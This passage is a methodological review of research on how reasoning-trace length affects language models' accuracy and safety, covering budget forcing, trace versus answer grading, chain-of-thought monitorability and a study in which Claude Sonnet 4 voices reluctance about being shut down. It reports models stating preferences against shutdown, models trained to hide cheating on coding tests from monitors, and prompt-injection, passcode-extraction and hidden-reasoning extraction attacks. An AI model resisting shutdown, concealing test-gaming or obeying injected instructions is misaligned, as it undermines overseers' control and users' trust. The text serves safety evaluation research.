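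It also matters whether the software requests an answer after cutting the reasoning short. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, gave a Qwen model 4,000 tokens for each GPQA question, and the model reached the limit before finishing on 96% of attempts. Closing the trace and requesting an answer raised accuracy by 56 points. An unfinished response counts as wrong on a mathematics or science test, but it would probably count as safe on a safety test because it contains no harmful answer. A low token limit could then make a model look safe only by preventing it from answering.

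Adding "Wait" to extend a trace can also make a model doubt a correct answer, as *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) found with the smallest of the R1 models used in SafeChain. Forced restarts lengthened its reasoning on AIME problems from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000, while accuracy steadily fell. In one case the model kept its correct solution through two restarts, then reopened parts of the problem it had already settled and ended with a wrong answer. The paper's explanation is that such models already check their own work, so an outside prompt makes them second-guess it unnecessarily. The effect varies between models. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), forced continuation left the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model largely unchanged but could lower that of a 70-billion-parameter one.

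A model with nothing left to add may also repeat itself. In one of Tarunokusumo and Cunha's examples, the trace keeps restating the same subtraction. A token count includes this repetition along with new reasoning, so a study could report that a model reasoned for 10,000 tokens when it had stopped making progress after 2,000.

Finally, forcing can make a model reason at lengths it rarely or never reached in training. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained the Qwen model by reinforcement learning with a limit of 4,000 tokens per response. Afterwards it averaged about 5,000 tokens on AIME problems even with a limit of 64,000, while the original model averaged 27,000 under the same conditions and was far more accurate. Using "Wait" to make the trained model continue added about 2,600 tokens but did not improve its accuracy on those problems. Its poor use of the extra tokens reflects how it was trained,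 so it would be weak evidence about how longer reasoning affects a model that normally reasons at length.

The same researchers also found that models trained on artificially cut traces lost much of their ability to benefit from longer reasoning, while models trained on naturally short traces did not.

### More forced reasoning, more varied answers

Ghosal and colleagues measured how accuracy changes as forced extensions accumulate. They gave the smallest R1 model about 1,300 grade-school mathematics problems. Without extensions, it used an average of 385 tokens and answered 82.2% correctly. As they added "Wait" to extend its reasoning, accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000. Accuracy also rose and then fell with two larger R1 models and two harder sets of problems.

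To see why, the researchers sampled several answers after each extension and calculated their entropy, a measure of how varied they were. The entropy rose from 0.23 at the natural length to 2.79 at about 6,100 tokens. If they used natural logarithms, this is equivalent to going from about 1.3 equally likely answers to about 16.

They propose that this variety explains both the rise and the fall. In their simplified model, answers lie along a line. The model's answers centre on a point at distance d from the best one and have variance σ_m². The reward falls off around the best answer with variance σ_r². Then:

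expected reward = 1/√(2π(σ_r² + σ_m²)) × exp(−d² / (2(σ_r² + σ_m²)))

This is highest when σ_r² + σ_m² = d². If the model's typical answer is far from the best one, more variety helps at first, because some answers land closer to it. Past that point, too many answers land elsewhere. If the typical answer is already good, any extra variety makes the results worse.

Part of the early gain would then come from more erratic answers rather than better reasoning. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Accuracy and entropy changed together, which does not show that one caused the other. Real mathematics answers also do not lie on a line where near misses earn partial credit. In the raspberry example, at least, the model used the extra reasoning to find and correct a specific error.

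Variety could also distort a safety test. Suppose forced continuation makes a model reverse its decision with probability p, whether or not the decision was safe. A safe rate of s then becomes s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p, which is higher than s whenever s is below 50%. With p at 20%, R1-1.5B's safe rate on StrongReject would rise from 19.2% to 31.5%, close to the 31.0% that Jiang and colleagues measured with MoreThink. Random reversals could therefore account for the whole gain, even if the model had become no more careful.

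But random reversals cannot explain all of SafeChain's results. They would have slightly lowered R1-70B's rate of safe responses, which instead rose from 55.3% to 86.9%. They also could not have raised R1-1.5B's rate on WildJailbreak from 48.8% to 61.2%. The additional reasoning or the repeated "Wait" pushed these models towards safe responses in particular.

In one comparison, Ghosal and colleagues separated the effect of the number of tokens from the effect of extending a trace. They let the model write several independent traces totaling about 16,000 tokens, instead of one trace of that length, and took the most common answer. Accuracy was about 10 points above the natural baseline, while the single extended trace was about 12 points below it. The extra computation was evidently not harmful in itself. But majority voting itself improves accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how well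 the model would do with one naturally long trace.

### Do naturally long traces fail in the same way?

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, argue that they do. They used budget forcing on R1-32B and found that, beyond about 7,000 tokens, the model abandoned correct answers more often than it corrected wrong ones. To check whether forcing caused this, they also ran the model without it, found 312 responses with more than 8,000 tokens of reasoning, and compared the accuracy of forced and unforced responses at similar lengths.

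| Reasoning tokens | Natural | Forced |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000–8,000 | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| 8,000–10,000 | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| 10,000–12,000 | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 47.3% | 48.2% |

The two columns are very close, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the decline is not an artefact of budget forcing. This conclusion depends on both columns covering the same problems, which they probably do not. The natural responses come from a pool of 560 attempts at AIME and MATH-500 problems. They were included because they were long, and most of them are for harder problems. Zhou and colleagues do not report which problems the forced group contained, but the group doesn't seem to be the AIME set from their main experiment, where forced accuracy was 55.8% at 12,000 tokens and 54.9% at 16,000.

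Similar average accuracies on different problems can hide a large effect of forcing. Suppose the model naturally needs 14,000 tokens for a set of hard problems and gets 47% of them right. Suppose also that it would get 70% of an easier set right at its natural length, but only 48% when forced to use 14,000 tokens. The two groups would score about the same at that length, even though forcing lowered accuracy on the easier problems by 22 points and the natural group scored low only because its problems were hard. Zhou and colleagues note that the model's choice of length correlates with difficulty.

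The comparison is also imprecise. At most 114 natural responses fall in the longest range, so the 47.3% has a margin of error of about 9 points, before counting any uncertainty in the forced figure.

The natural responses are also hard to reconcile with another measurement of the same model. Li and colleagues found an average trace of 2,226 tokens and an accuracy of 93.2% on MATH-500. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 312 natural responses exceed 8,000 tokens. Even if these include all 60 AIME responses, at least 252 come from MATH-500, and those alone would bring the MATH-500 average above 4,000. Overall accuracy across the 560 natural responses was only about 55%. Different prompts or settings might explain some of the gap, but it is wide enough that someone should repeat the measurement before relying on it.

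Zhou and colleagues also read 80 cases in which the model gave up a correct answer, and classed 67.5% as genuine overthinking because the model explicitly reconsidered. In their main example, the reconsideration begins with "Wait", the same word their software inserts. Phrases such as "actually" or "let me reconsider" also appeared in 71% of the 312 natural traces. It remains unknown how many of the 80 reversals would have happened without the insertion.

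Muennighoff and colleagues compared natural and forced lengths on the same 30 AIME problems. For natural length, they sampled responses to each problem until one fell under a given token limit. Accuracy fell as they relaxed the limit and admitted longer responses. When they controlled length by budget forcing, accuracy rose with length. They suspect that in short natural responses the model was on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. The two conditions allowed different amounts of randomness in the output, and 30 problems is a small sample. But the result shows that natural and forced length can have opposite relationships with accuracy even on the same problems.

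### Controls for forced length

Varying the extension phrase is the easiest improvement. A safety study could extend every trace separately with "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively", a phrase that suggests carrying on, and no text at all, then compare the safe rates at equal lengths. If only "Wait" made responses safer, the benefit would come from the prompt to reconsider. A consistent benefit across all five would be better evidence that the additional reasoning improves safety.

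Neutral insertions can separate the effect of the inserted words from the effect of length. The software could insert "Wait" once, partway through a trace, and then let the model stop on its own. For short traces, it could replace the LessThink sentence with one of the same length that does not mention answering, such as a statement that the user has sent a message. Since both traces would be equally short, any difference in results would come from the wording. Harmless requests should go through the same conditions to show whether an insertion makes the model more careful or only more inclined to refuse.

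The comparison that Zhou and colleagues attempted needs forced and natural traces matched on both prompt and length. An experimenter could sample many natural responses to each prompt, then pair each forced trace with a natural one of about the same length. This can take many attempts. Muennighoff and colleagues needed an average of 655 per response at their tightest length limit. Some prompts will have no natural match, because the model never writes 10,000 tokens about a plain request for a weapon. Forced results at that length would then be little guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

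Even matched traces differ in why the model kept reasoning. A model that naturally writes 5,000 tokens has usually found more to reason about, whereas one forced to write 5,000 was ready to answer earlier. Experimenters could record the answer the model was about to give when it first tried to stop, then check whether the forced reasoning changed it.

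## Twelve open models: grading the final answer or the reasoning text

Jiang and colleagues graded each trace and answer together for their main SafeChain results. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) graded the two separately and found that as the reasoning grew longer, the final answers became safer or stayed about the same, while the traces became much less safe.

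The twelve open models tested have 8 to 32 billion parameters and include models from the DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi families. Budget forcing set their reasoning budgets to between 100 and 16,000 tokens.

### Three tests, each graded two ways

The prompt injection test had 500 prompts, each with a task, some text to work on and an unrelated question hidden in the text. In one prompt, the model had to explain a law from a short description that ended with a question about what a book is primarily made of. The model passed if it ignored the question.

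In the prompt extraction test, the model's instructions contained a secret passcode, and a user tried to get it, for example by asking the model to convert its instructions to Python code. The model failed if it revealed the exact passcode. The third test consisted of 450 harmful requests, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model had refused them.

The table shows how the share of prompts that models handled safely changed as the budget grew.

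| Test | Graded on the final answer | Graded on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B rose from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% to below 20% |
| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B rose from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B fell by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B stayed around 70% | Models fell by 20% to 40% |

The examples come from different models, but the averages across all twelve show the same split.

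The results for final answers resemble those of Zaremba and colleagues for o1. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to their prompts, which explicitly told the models to ignore instructions in the data or to keep passcodes secret. A longer trace gave a model more room to recall that rule.

Two features of the experiment could have distorted those gains. The forced cut-off may have caused some of the failures at low budgets. The injection score doesn't require a useful answer to the main task, so a model that wrote nonsense after 16,000 tokens would pass.

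Wu and colleagues suggest that refusals stayed flat because harmful requests are often ambiguous. Another possible explanation is that whether a model complies is settled early in its reasoning. Ri and colleagues cut each reasoning trace off after the first fifth of its natural length and generated eight answers from it. The eight answers usually agreed on whether to refuse, so the outcome was mostly fixed by that point. When Ri and colleagues varied the length directly, however, compliance tended to rise with length in most of their models, for both harmful and harmless prompts.

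### Why longer traces fail more often

The way traces are graded guarantees part of the decline. A trace fails if it contains a forbidden passage anywhere, so a passcode in the first 100 tokens still counts after 16,000. Under budget forcing, long traces begin the same way as short ones. Apart from random variation, the share of traces containing a passcode could therefore only rise with the budget, and the experiment could measure only how fast it rose.

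This guarantee is weaker for harmful requests, because a grader that judges the whole trace might accept a trace that ends in a firm refusal. The decline was also smallest on the harmful-request test.

Wu and colleagues express the argument as a formula. Suppose that every token has at least a probability p of being forbidden, given that none has appeared before it. The chance of getting past one token safely is then at most 1 − p, and the chance of getting past L tokens is at most (1 − p) multiplied by itself L times. So:

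P(at least one forbidden token in L tokens) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is exactly 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, the probabilities are:

| Length of trace | Chance of at least one forbidden token |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 9.5% |
| 4,000 tokens | 33.0% |
| 16,000 tokens | 79.8% |

In this example, the model is no more likely to produce unsafe text late in a trace than early in it. Its 16,000-token traces fail 80 times as often as its 100-token traces only because they contain more text to check.

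The bound assumes the risk never falls below p, which is unlikely to hold for a whole trace. If a model decides to refuse after 1,000 tokens and the risk then drops to zero, the total stays at 9.5% however long the trace gets.

The figures for R1-Qwen-14B also suggest that the risk per token isn't constant. About 10% of its traces failed the injection test at 100 tokens. At a constant risk, fewer than 2% would remain clean by 4,000 tokens and practically none by 16,000. If the reported "below 20%" is in the high teens, many more traces stayed clean than a constant risk predicts. The risk may be highest near the start, when the model restates the prompt. Or some prompts may be much riskier than others, so that the traces still clean after thousands of tokens come mostly from the safer ones.

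Other work also finds uneven risk. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for harmful reasoning, reports that some models override their safety rules gradually while others switch abruptly to planning harm. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that risk is concentrated near the end of unsafe traces, but its evidence is indirect. The conclusion is inferred from correlations across 19 models between the amount of harmful text in the traces and how well the trace's risk matched the answer's. A mismatch between trace and answer doesn't show where in the trace the harmful text appeared.

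### Quoting an attack in order to reject it

A trace can contain forbidden text because the model is being careful. In the injection example, a model might write that the data contains a question about what a book is made of, that the answer is paper, and that it should ignore the question because answering is not part of the task. The final answer would pass, but the trace would fail if the grader searched for "paper", which the dataset lists as the sign that a model has answered the hidden question.

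*K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model of that name, describes this in a similar password test, where the model sometimes wrote the real password in its trace while working out whether the user had entered it correctly. More checking gives a model more chances to do this, so the same reasoning could keep the password out of the final answer while revealing it in the trace.

Whether such a failure matters depends on what the attacker wants and who can read the trace. Wu and colleagues say their injection result is the least worrying in practice, because the attacker usually wants to change the final output. A passcode in a visible trace is a leak, even if the model wrote it only to check the user's input. Harmful instructions in a visible trace are also usable, even if the model then refuses.

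The same split appears in research on privacy. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that larger reasoning budgets made models more cautious in their answers but leak more personal data in their traces. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), turning reasoning on reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked protected records from 55% to 42%. But with reasoning on, 65% of its replies leaked them in either the answer or the trace. Turning reasoning on would therefore make leaks to users less frequent if the operator hides traces and more frequent if it shows them.

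Hiding traces offers incomplete protection. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which people tried to extract the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini. Participants succeeded at least ten times with each model in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

Hiding a trace also does nothing if the model can act while it is still reasoning. Wu and colleagues told open models that they could call software tools from within their traces, then planted instructions to make a particular call. Phi-4-reasoning resisted 100% of these attacks with a budget of 100 tokens, but about 87% with a budget of 8,000. Counting any failure in the trace makes sense here, because one unauthorised payment is harmful however careful the rest of the reasoning is. However, the tools were simulated, and a real system might not execute a call that the model wrote only to discuss.

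### Misbehaviour that is easier to detect in longer traces

A longer trace can also look less safe because it gives a reader more evidence of misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases whether its trace is short or long. If a reader catches half of the misbehaviour in short traces and 80% in long ones, which contain more detail, the measured rate rises from 5% to 8% even though the model's behaviour has not changed.

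False alarms can widen the gap. The measured rate is:

measured rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

If the reader wrongly flags 1% of innocent short traces and 5% of innocent long ones, the measured rates become 5.9% and 12.5%.

Automated graders make more mistakes on traces than on answers. *Beyond Safe Answers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared six graders' labels with those of five people on the traces and answers that one R1 model wrote for 100 prompts. All six graders were less accurate on traces, by 5 to 24 percentage points. GPT-4o was the most accurate on both, at 90% on answers and 85% on traces. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that tools for detecting personal data in traces failed in ways that depended on the model and its writing style, which forced restarts can change.

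### Whether longer traces are easier to monitor

Researchers call a model monitorable if someone who reads its traces can tell when it is misbehaving. The reader, or monitor, is usually another AI model. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's December 2025 paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found longer traces generally more monitorable. If so, the bias in the example above is realistic. But the DiffusionGemma study compared two related models and found them about equally monitorable, even though one wrote shorter traces in every test.

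Training a model to write more may not help. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had learned to conceal its cheating on programming tasks, where it wrote programs that passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones. They then trained it in two ways, one rewarding longer traces and the other rewarding traces that were informative about the program that followed.

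| Model | Average trace length | Cheating that the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 53 tokens | 1.4% |
| Rewarded for length | 233 tokens | 3.9% |
| Rewarded for informative traces | 237 tokens | 37.4% |

The two trained models wrote traces of almost the same length, but the monitor caught nearly ten times as much cheating in the informative ones. The difference remained among traces of 61 to 150 tokens, where the monitor caught 2.1% of cheating before the model was trained to write informative traces and 32.0% afterward.

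This is good evidence that extra tokens alone are not enough, at least in a model that has learned to conceal its cheating. The same paper's results on harmful requests are weaker evidence. Rewarding length did not help the monitor there, but the traces already averaged more than 480 tokens under a cap of 500, so they had little room to grow. And when an earlier round of training had shortened a model's traces, rewarding length restored monitorability about as well as the researchers' own method.

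Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained a small R1 model on mathematics with different limits on response length. Its monitorability score, which combines how often a monitor catches real influences on the answer with how often it avoids false alarms, fell from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with a limit of 8,192. The limit applied during training, so this doesn't show that a given model's longer traces are harder to monitor.

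Xiong and colleagues also found that models were less monitorable on harder tasks. Difficulty could therefore be a confounder here too, hiding a benefit of longer reasoning.

A monitor's catch rate also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, added irrelevant details to prompts to sway seven models' decisions. When the prompt told the model to act on the detail and conceal it, a monitor caught 60% to 94% of the changed decisions. When the prompt only mentioned the detail in passing, the catch rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task. In one of these two, the rate rose from 12% to 51% when the model had to connect several facts to see why the detail mattered. The extra reasoning text probably helps a monitor most when the model needs to write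 out the reasoning behind its misbehaviour.

Each study has to measure how well its own grader works on short and long traces, because these results don't support a single correction for length.

### Ways to correct for length

Grading answers and traces separately is the simplest improvement, and it prevents a change in one from hiding a change in the other. Yun and colleagues found an unsafe trace with a safe answer in 25.2% of an R1 model's responses to one set of harmful requests, and a safe trace with an unsafe answer in 1.3%. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), graders applied the same privacy rules to both parts and found that each contained leaks the other did not. But even with separate grades, the length of a trace can still affect its score.

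Dividing by the number of tokens removes some of that effect. Gao and colleagues measure the share of a trace's tokens that belong to harmful passages, and across their models this share tended to be lower where responses were longer and had longer sentences. This doesn't show that length makes a model safer, since the models also differed in size and training. The measure can also make long traces look safer than they are. A 50-token recipe for poison takes up 10% of a 500-token trace and 1% of a 5,000-token one, but it is equally dangerous in both.

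Researchers could calculate a better rate by following each trace only until its first failure. For every block of 1,000 tokens, they would take the traces that had not failed before it and report the share that failed within it. If that share stayed constant from block to block, longer traces would be failing more often only because they contain more text. A rising share would suggest that something gets worse as the model continues, which would be much more worrying than the original curve.

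Graders might also judge long traces more harshly because they expect them to be worse. Researchers could guard against this by showing graders passages of equal length in random order, without the reasoning budget or the rest of the trace. Each passage would need some surrounding text, because a model that quotes an instruction to reject it seems to be following it if the passage ends too soon. Even with this method, a longer trace would still have more passages in which it could fail.

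Human checks within length bands address detection bias most directly. People would label a random sample of short traces and a random sample of long ones, including traces that the automated grader had passed. This gives a catch rate and a false-alarm rate for each band, which researchers can use to correct the measured rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

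In the earlier example, the corrected rate is (5.9 − 1) / (50 − 1) = 10% for short traces and (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 10% for long ones, so the apparent increase disappears.

The samples would have to be large. If 10% of traces contain misbehaviour, 100 traces per band would include only about ten examples, too few to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 80%. The human labels are also imperfect. The five people in Yun and colleagues' study agreed well but far from completely, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement.

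## The inverse scaling study: three ways of varying length

Grading only the final answer avoids the problem that longer traces contain more text in which something can go wrong. Gema and colleagues graded their models this way, mostly on questions whose answer was a number or one of two options. They also varied reasoning length in three ways, so their results show how much a finding can depend on how length is varied.

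The study looked for inverse scaling, in which increasing something that usually improves performance makes it worse. It tested nine models: three Claude models from Anthropic, three of OpenAI's o-series, and the open models DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B.

### The three setups

In the controlled setup, the researchers prompted the model with a token budget, a keyword such as "think", "think harder" or "ultrathink", and an instruction in capitals to use all of its thinking tokens. The largest budget was 16,384 tokens. For the o-series, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings instead of a token budget. They ran every question three times at each budget and averaged all the responses to each request.

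In the natural setup, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but did not mention a budget. The researchers sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. They then grouped the responses by rank across all questions and compared the five groups, from shortest to longest. Splitting each question's responses at their median length would work the same way, but with two groups instead of five.

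The cautioned setup again used budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, but included an instruction that the model didn't need to use the full budget.

| Setup | Source of the differences in length | Confounders removed | Confounders left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Budget and keyword in the prompt | Difficulty; confusion that makes a single attempt longer | Wording of the request; padding to fill the budget |
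| Natural | Randomness between attempts | Difficulty; wording of the request | Confusion that makes a single attempt longer |
| Cautioned | Optional budget in the prompt | Difficulty; pressure to fill the budget | The budget as a hint about how hard the question is |

All three setups control for question difficulty, because every question contributes equally to every budget or rank. The controlled setup also passes a basic manipulation check, because every model wrote more when asked to. However, Gema and colleagues note that R1 wrote far more than the Claude or OpenAI models in response to the same prompt.

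The main weakness of the controlled setup is that an instruction to "ultrathink" may suggest that a question is harder than it looks. The study contains evidence that models react to such hints. In one test, the researchers disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles such as the Birthday Paradox. Models often recognised the puzzle and attempted the complicated solution. OpenAI's o3 did better when extra irrelevant text made the puzzle harder to recognise.

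The natural setup has no such instruction, but it shares the weakness of other within-question comparisons. It sorts responses by the length they turned out to have, and a model that gets confused might both reason for longer and answer wrongly. A reader raised this objection under a LessWrong post by Gema and colleagues, but about the token budgets. It doesn't apply there because the researchers averaged the long and short responses to each budget together.

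### Where the setups disagree

The simplest task was counting. In one example from Gema and colleagues, the model has an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel. The model must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two, and the researchers added between one and five distractors like this probability.

Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, in both the controlled and the natural setup. With five distractors, R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest natural responses to 30% for its longest, but there was no such decline in the controlled setup.

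The logic puzzles produced a wider disagreement. Each of the 200 puzzles gave clues about several people and asked, for example, where in a row the person who likes salmon is standing. In the natural setup, all nine models were less accurate in their longer responses. In the controlled setup, the three Claude models and o3-mini tended to improve with more reasoning, and most of the others showed no clear trend. (The paper describes R1's controlled results inconsistently, as a pronounced decline in one place and as flat or noisy in another.)

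Longer reasoning doesn't always look worse in the natural setup than it does when a budget is requested. In another task, models predicted students' grades from details such as study time, sleep and stress. Without worked examples in the prompt, Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini clearly got worse as the requested budget rose, but Opus 4 showed no clear trend in the natural setup.

Results in the cautioned setup sometimes matched those in one of the other setups and sometimes matched neither. On the puzzles, o3-mini's performance declined in both the cautioned and natural setups, while Sonnet 3.7's improved in both the cautioned and controlled setups. On the grades, the performance of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 declined less when they were free to leave part of the budget unused, so pressure to fill the budget may have caused some of their decline in the controlled setup.

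The most convincing capability result is the Claude models' decline on the counting questions, because it appeared in all three setups. A hint in the prompt could explain the decline in the controlled setup, and confusion could explain it in the natural setup, but neither could explain both. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also got worse with larger budgets on 200 more naturally worded questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote with fluent, plausible distractors.

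The researchers designed these questions to bring out a decline, so the results don't mean that Claude models generally get worse as they reason for longer. Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini showed no decline on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, though their traces there stayed below 1,000 tokens, so the test covered only a short range of lengths.

### Why the longest natural responses do badly

Gema and colleagues read the shortest and longest natural responses to the puzzles. In the short ones the model worked through the clues systematically, while in the long ones it tested too many hypotheses and kept doubting deductions it had already made. Zhou and colleagues reported something similar in forced traces, where the model abandoned correct answers. Gema and colleagues suggest that a stated budget may make models explore more cautiously, which would explain why the controlled setup showed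 a smaller decline.

That is possible, but confusion could produce the same disagreement even if length did no harm. Imagine a model that gets confused on 30% of its attempts at any question. Confused attempts are always longer than the others, and 20% of them are correct, compared with 70% of the rest. The longest of five responses will be a confused one unless the model avoids confusion all five times:

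P(longest response is confused) = 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83

accuracy of longest responses = 0.17 × 70% + 0.83 × 20% = 28%

The shortest response is almost never a confused one, so its accuracy is 70%. When the responses are ranked by length, accuracy therefore falls from 70% to 28%, close to R1's fall on the counting questions. If the budget doesn't affect how often the model gets confused, the controlled setup would show no fall, because average accuracy would be 55% at every budget.

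The traces give some support to both explanations. On the counting questions, models tended to get distracted at first, then consider the simple answer, and finally return to the distractors. The early distraction suggests that the models were confused before their reasoning grew long. But a model that stopped at the simple answer would have been right, so the extra reasoning may also have done harm. Researchers could ask the model for an answer at several points in each trace and check whether the longest responses were already worse early on.

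The two setups also cover different lengths. For Claude models, the controlled range starts with no reasoning. A puzzle with dozens of clues is hard to solve that way, so any reasoning is likely to help. The natural range starts with the shortest of five full attempts. The two newer Claude models also wrote longer traces on the puzzles in the natural setup than in the other two setups. Accuracy could rise with length at first and then fall, with each setup covering a different part of the curve.

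### Answers about being switched off

To test safety, Gema and colleagues used 15 sets of questions from a 2023 collection by Ethan Perez and colleagues. The questions cover topics such as seeking power, accepting changes to the model's goals and coordinating with other AI systems. One set, Survival Instinct, has 953 questions about being switched off. In one question, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which must choose whether or not it is okay with that.

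The table shows how often three of the models chose the answer that accepts being switched off.

| Model | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 47% |
| OpenAI o3 | 72% | 76% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71–72% | 71–72% |

The wording of Sonnet 4's responses changed too. With reasoning off, it tended to dismiss the question by writing that it had no sense of self-preservation. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, it wrote that it would prefer to keep operating, but it usually discussed the matter in practical terms. One response described discontinuing a system that causes problems as standard business practice. With 16,384 tokens, it wrote more emotionally and at greater length about itself, and one response described "a deep reluctance" about no longer being able to interact, learn or help people.

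Even in its long responses, Sonnet 4 often questioned whether the preference was real or only simulated, and it tended to present the preference as a wish to go on helping users. Gema and colleagues think the doubt distinguishes these responses from more worrying kinds of self-preservation. Their description comes from reading examples, not from counting how often each kind of language appeared. Such answers also may not predict what a model does when it can resist, which *SurvAIval* (2026) tests in agents that use tools.

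### The starting point with reasoning off

Sonnet 4's range of budgets begins at zero, where the researchers turned its reasoning off. They also replaced the instruction to analyse the problem step by step with one that told the model not to think and to answer directly. The total change therefore has two parts:

change from 0 to 16,384 = (change from 0 to 1,024) + (change from 1,024 to 16,384)

In the first part, the reasoning mode, the prompt and the length all change together. Only the second part compares shorter and longer reasoning, and even there the prompt's instruction to reason gets stronger as the budget grows.

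Other results from the study show how much turning reasoning on can matter, apart from its length. On questions about accepting changes to their goals, several models gave fewer of the desired answers with reasoning on, but the effect largely levelled off as reasoning got longer. Opus 4 showed a similar pattern when predicting grades. The correlation between its predictions and the real grades fell from 0.30 with reasoning off to 0.20 at the smallest reasoning budget and 0.14 at the largest, so well over half of the drop came from the step between no reasoning and a little.

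The changes in Sonnet 4's wording suggest that the same may be true of its answers about shutdown. At 1,024 tokens, it had already moved from flat denials to acknowledging preferences. But Gema and colleagues also describe its decline on these questions as consistent and say its self-reflection deepened progressively with length. Turning reasoning on and making it longer probably both contributed. A fairer estimate of the effect of length would exclude the zero-token budget, at which the model wasn't reasoning.

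The zero point also complicates the contrast with o3, whose reasoning users could not turn off. o3's rise from 72% to 76% covers only the low, medium and high settings, whereas Sonnet 4's fall includes the switch from no reasoning to some. Without reasoning, o3 might have accepted shutdown even more often, and its overall trend could have been downward.

### What else could have changed the answers

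The instruction to use every token may matter more here than in mathematics. A model can use a large budget to check its deductions on a puzzle, but it has little to check when asked how it feels about being unplugged. To fill thousands of tokens it has to elaborate, and an obvious way is to introspect more. Sonnet 4 might have written much less about its feelings if it had been allowed to stop early.

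The other two setups could have tested this, but Gema and colleagues report the safety questions only in the controlled setup. Their appendix covers all 15 sets of questions in that setup, but gives cautioned results only for the counting, grade and puzzle tasks. In the version published in December 2025, they argue that their findings are robust to wording because inverse scaling appears with all three kinds of prompt. That argument supports the Claude results on counting questions but not the shutdown results, which come from the controlled setup alone. The puzzle results show that a trend can reverse when the prompt changes.

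Sonnet 4's answers may also have become more varied, as an R1 model's did when Ghosal and colleagues forced it to reason for longer. Random choices would pull its acceptance rate towards 50%, so part of the fall from 60% could come from inconsistency rather than a stronger preference for survival.

The three runs of each question could help separate these possibilities. If Sonnet 4 often gave different answers to the same question at the largest budget, indecision would be plausible. If it consistently rejected shutdown on some questions where it had accepted it with less reasoning, a shift in its stated preferences would be more likely. The more emotional wording favours a real shift, but an undecided model might write that way too.

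### One set of questions out of 15

Gema and colleagues chose to focus on Survival Instinct because its trends were clear. With 15 sets of questions and nine models, there were 135 pairs in which a trend could appear, and some would appear by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about seven:

135 × 0.05 = 6.75

About half of those would point in the unsafe direction. But the researchers used a stricter rule, counting a result as rising or falling only if it changed by more than 2 percentage points and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. For two equally precise results, chance produces such a gap only about 0.6% of the time, so it would produce fewer than one false trend on average across the 135 pairs.

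That figure assumes the researchers compared two budgets fixed in advance. If a gap between any two of six budgets could count as a trend, the chance of a false trend for each pair of model and question set rises to about 6%, and the expected number of false trends rises to about eight. Eight is an upper estimate because some models had fewer than six budgets.

In their summary, the researchers mark about 23 of the 135 pairs as having a clear trend, so chance is unlikely to account for all of them. But 16 of the 23 belong to the two Qwen models. Those 16 trends are weak evidence about Claude or OpenAI models, and some may reflect the change from an empty trace to one with some reasoning.

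Sonnet 4's fall from 60% to 47% is also too large to be explained by chance. The published paper treats three runs of the same question as three separate observations, which can make the results look more precise than they are. But even if we count each of the 953 questions only once, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points. The fall is more than five times that, and chance would almost never produce such a large gap, even in 135 attempts.

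The same calculation gives a much weaker result for o3. Its rise of 4 points is only about twice its standard error, and chance would produce several gaps of that size among 135 comparisons. Counting all three runs separately makes the rise look more statistically significant, but it is still weak evidence that longer reasoning makes o3 more willing to accept shutdown.

Selecting the clearest trend causes a different problem for Sonnet 4, whose result can be real and still be unusual. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that most of the trends across the safety questions are weak or noisy, and that only Sonnet 4 showed a consistent decline on Survival Instinct. They conclude that such effects depend on the model and the task. The warning in their abstract that extended reasoning "may amplify concerning behaviors" is easy to read as a broader claim than the data support.

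Several of the 15 sets are also only loosely related to safety. Four test whether a model knows facts about itself, such as its architecture or its lack of internet access. Another covers a puzzle in decision theory. Neither a flat nor a falling trend on these questions would show whether longer reasoning is safe.

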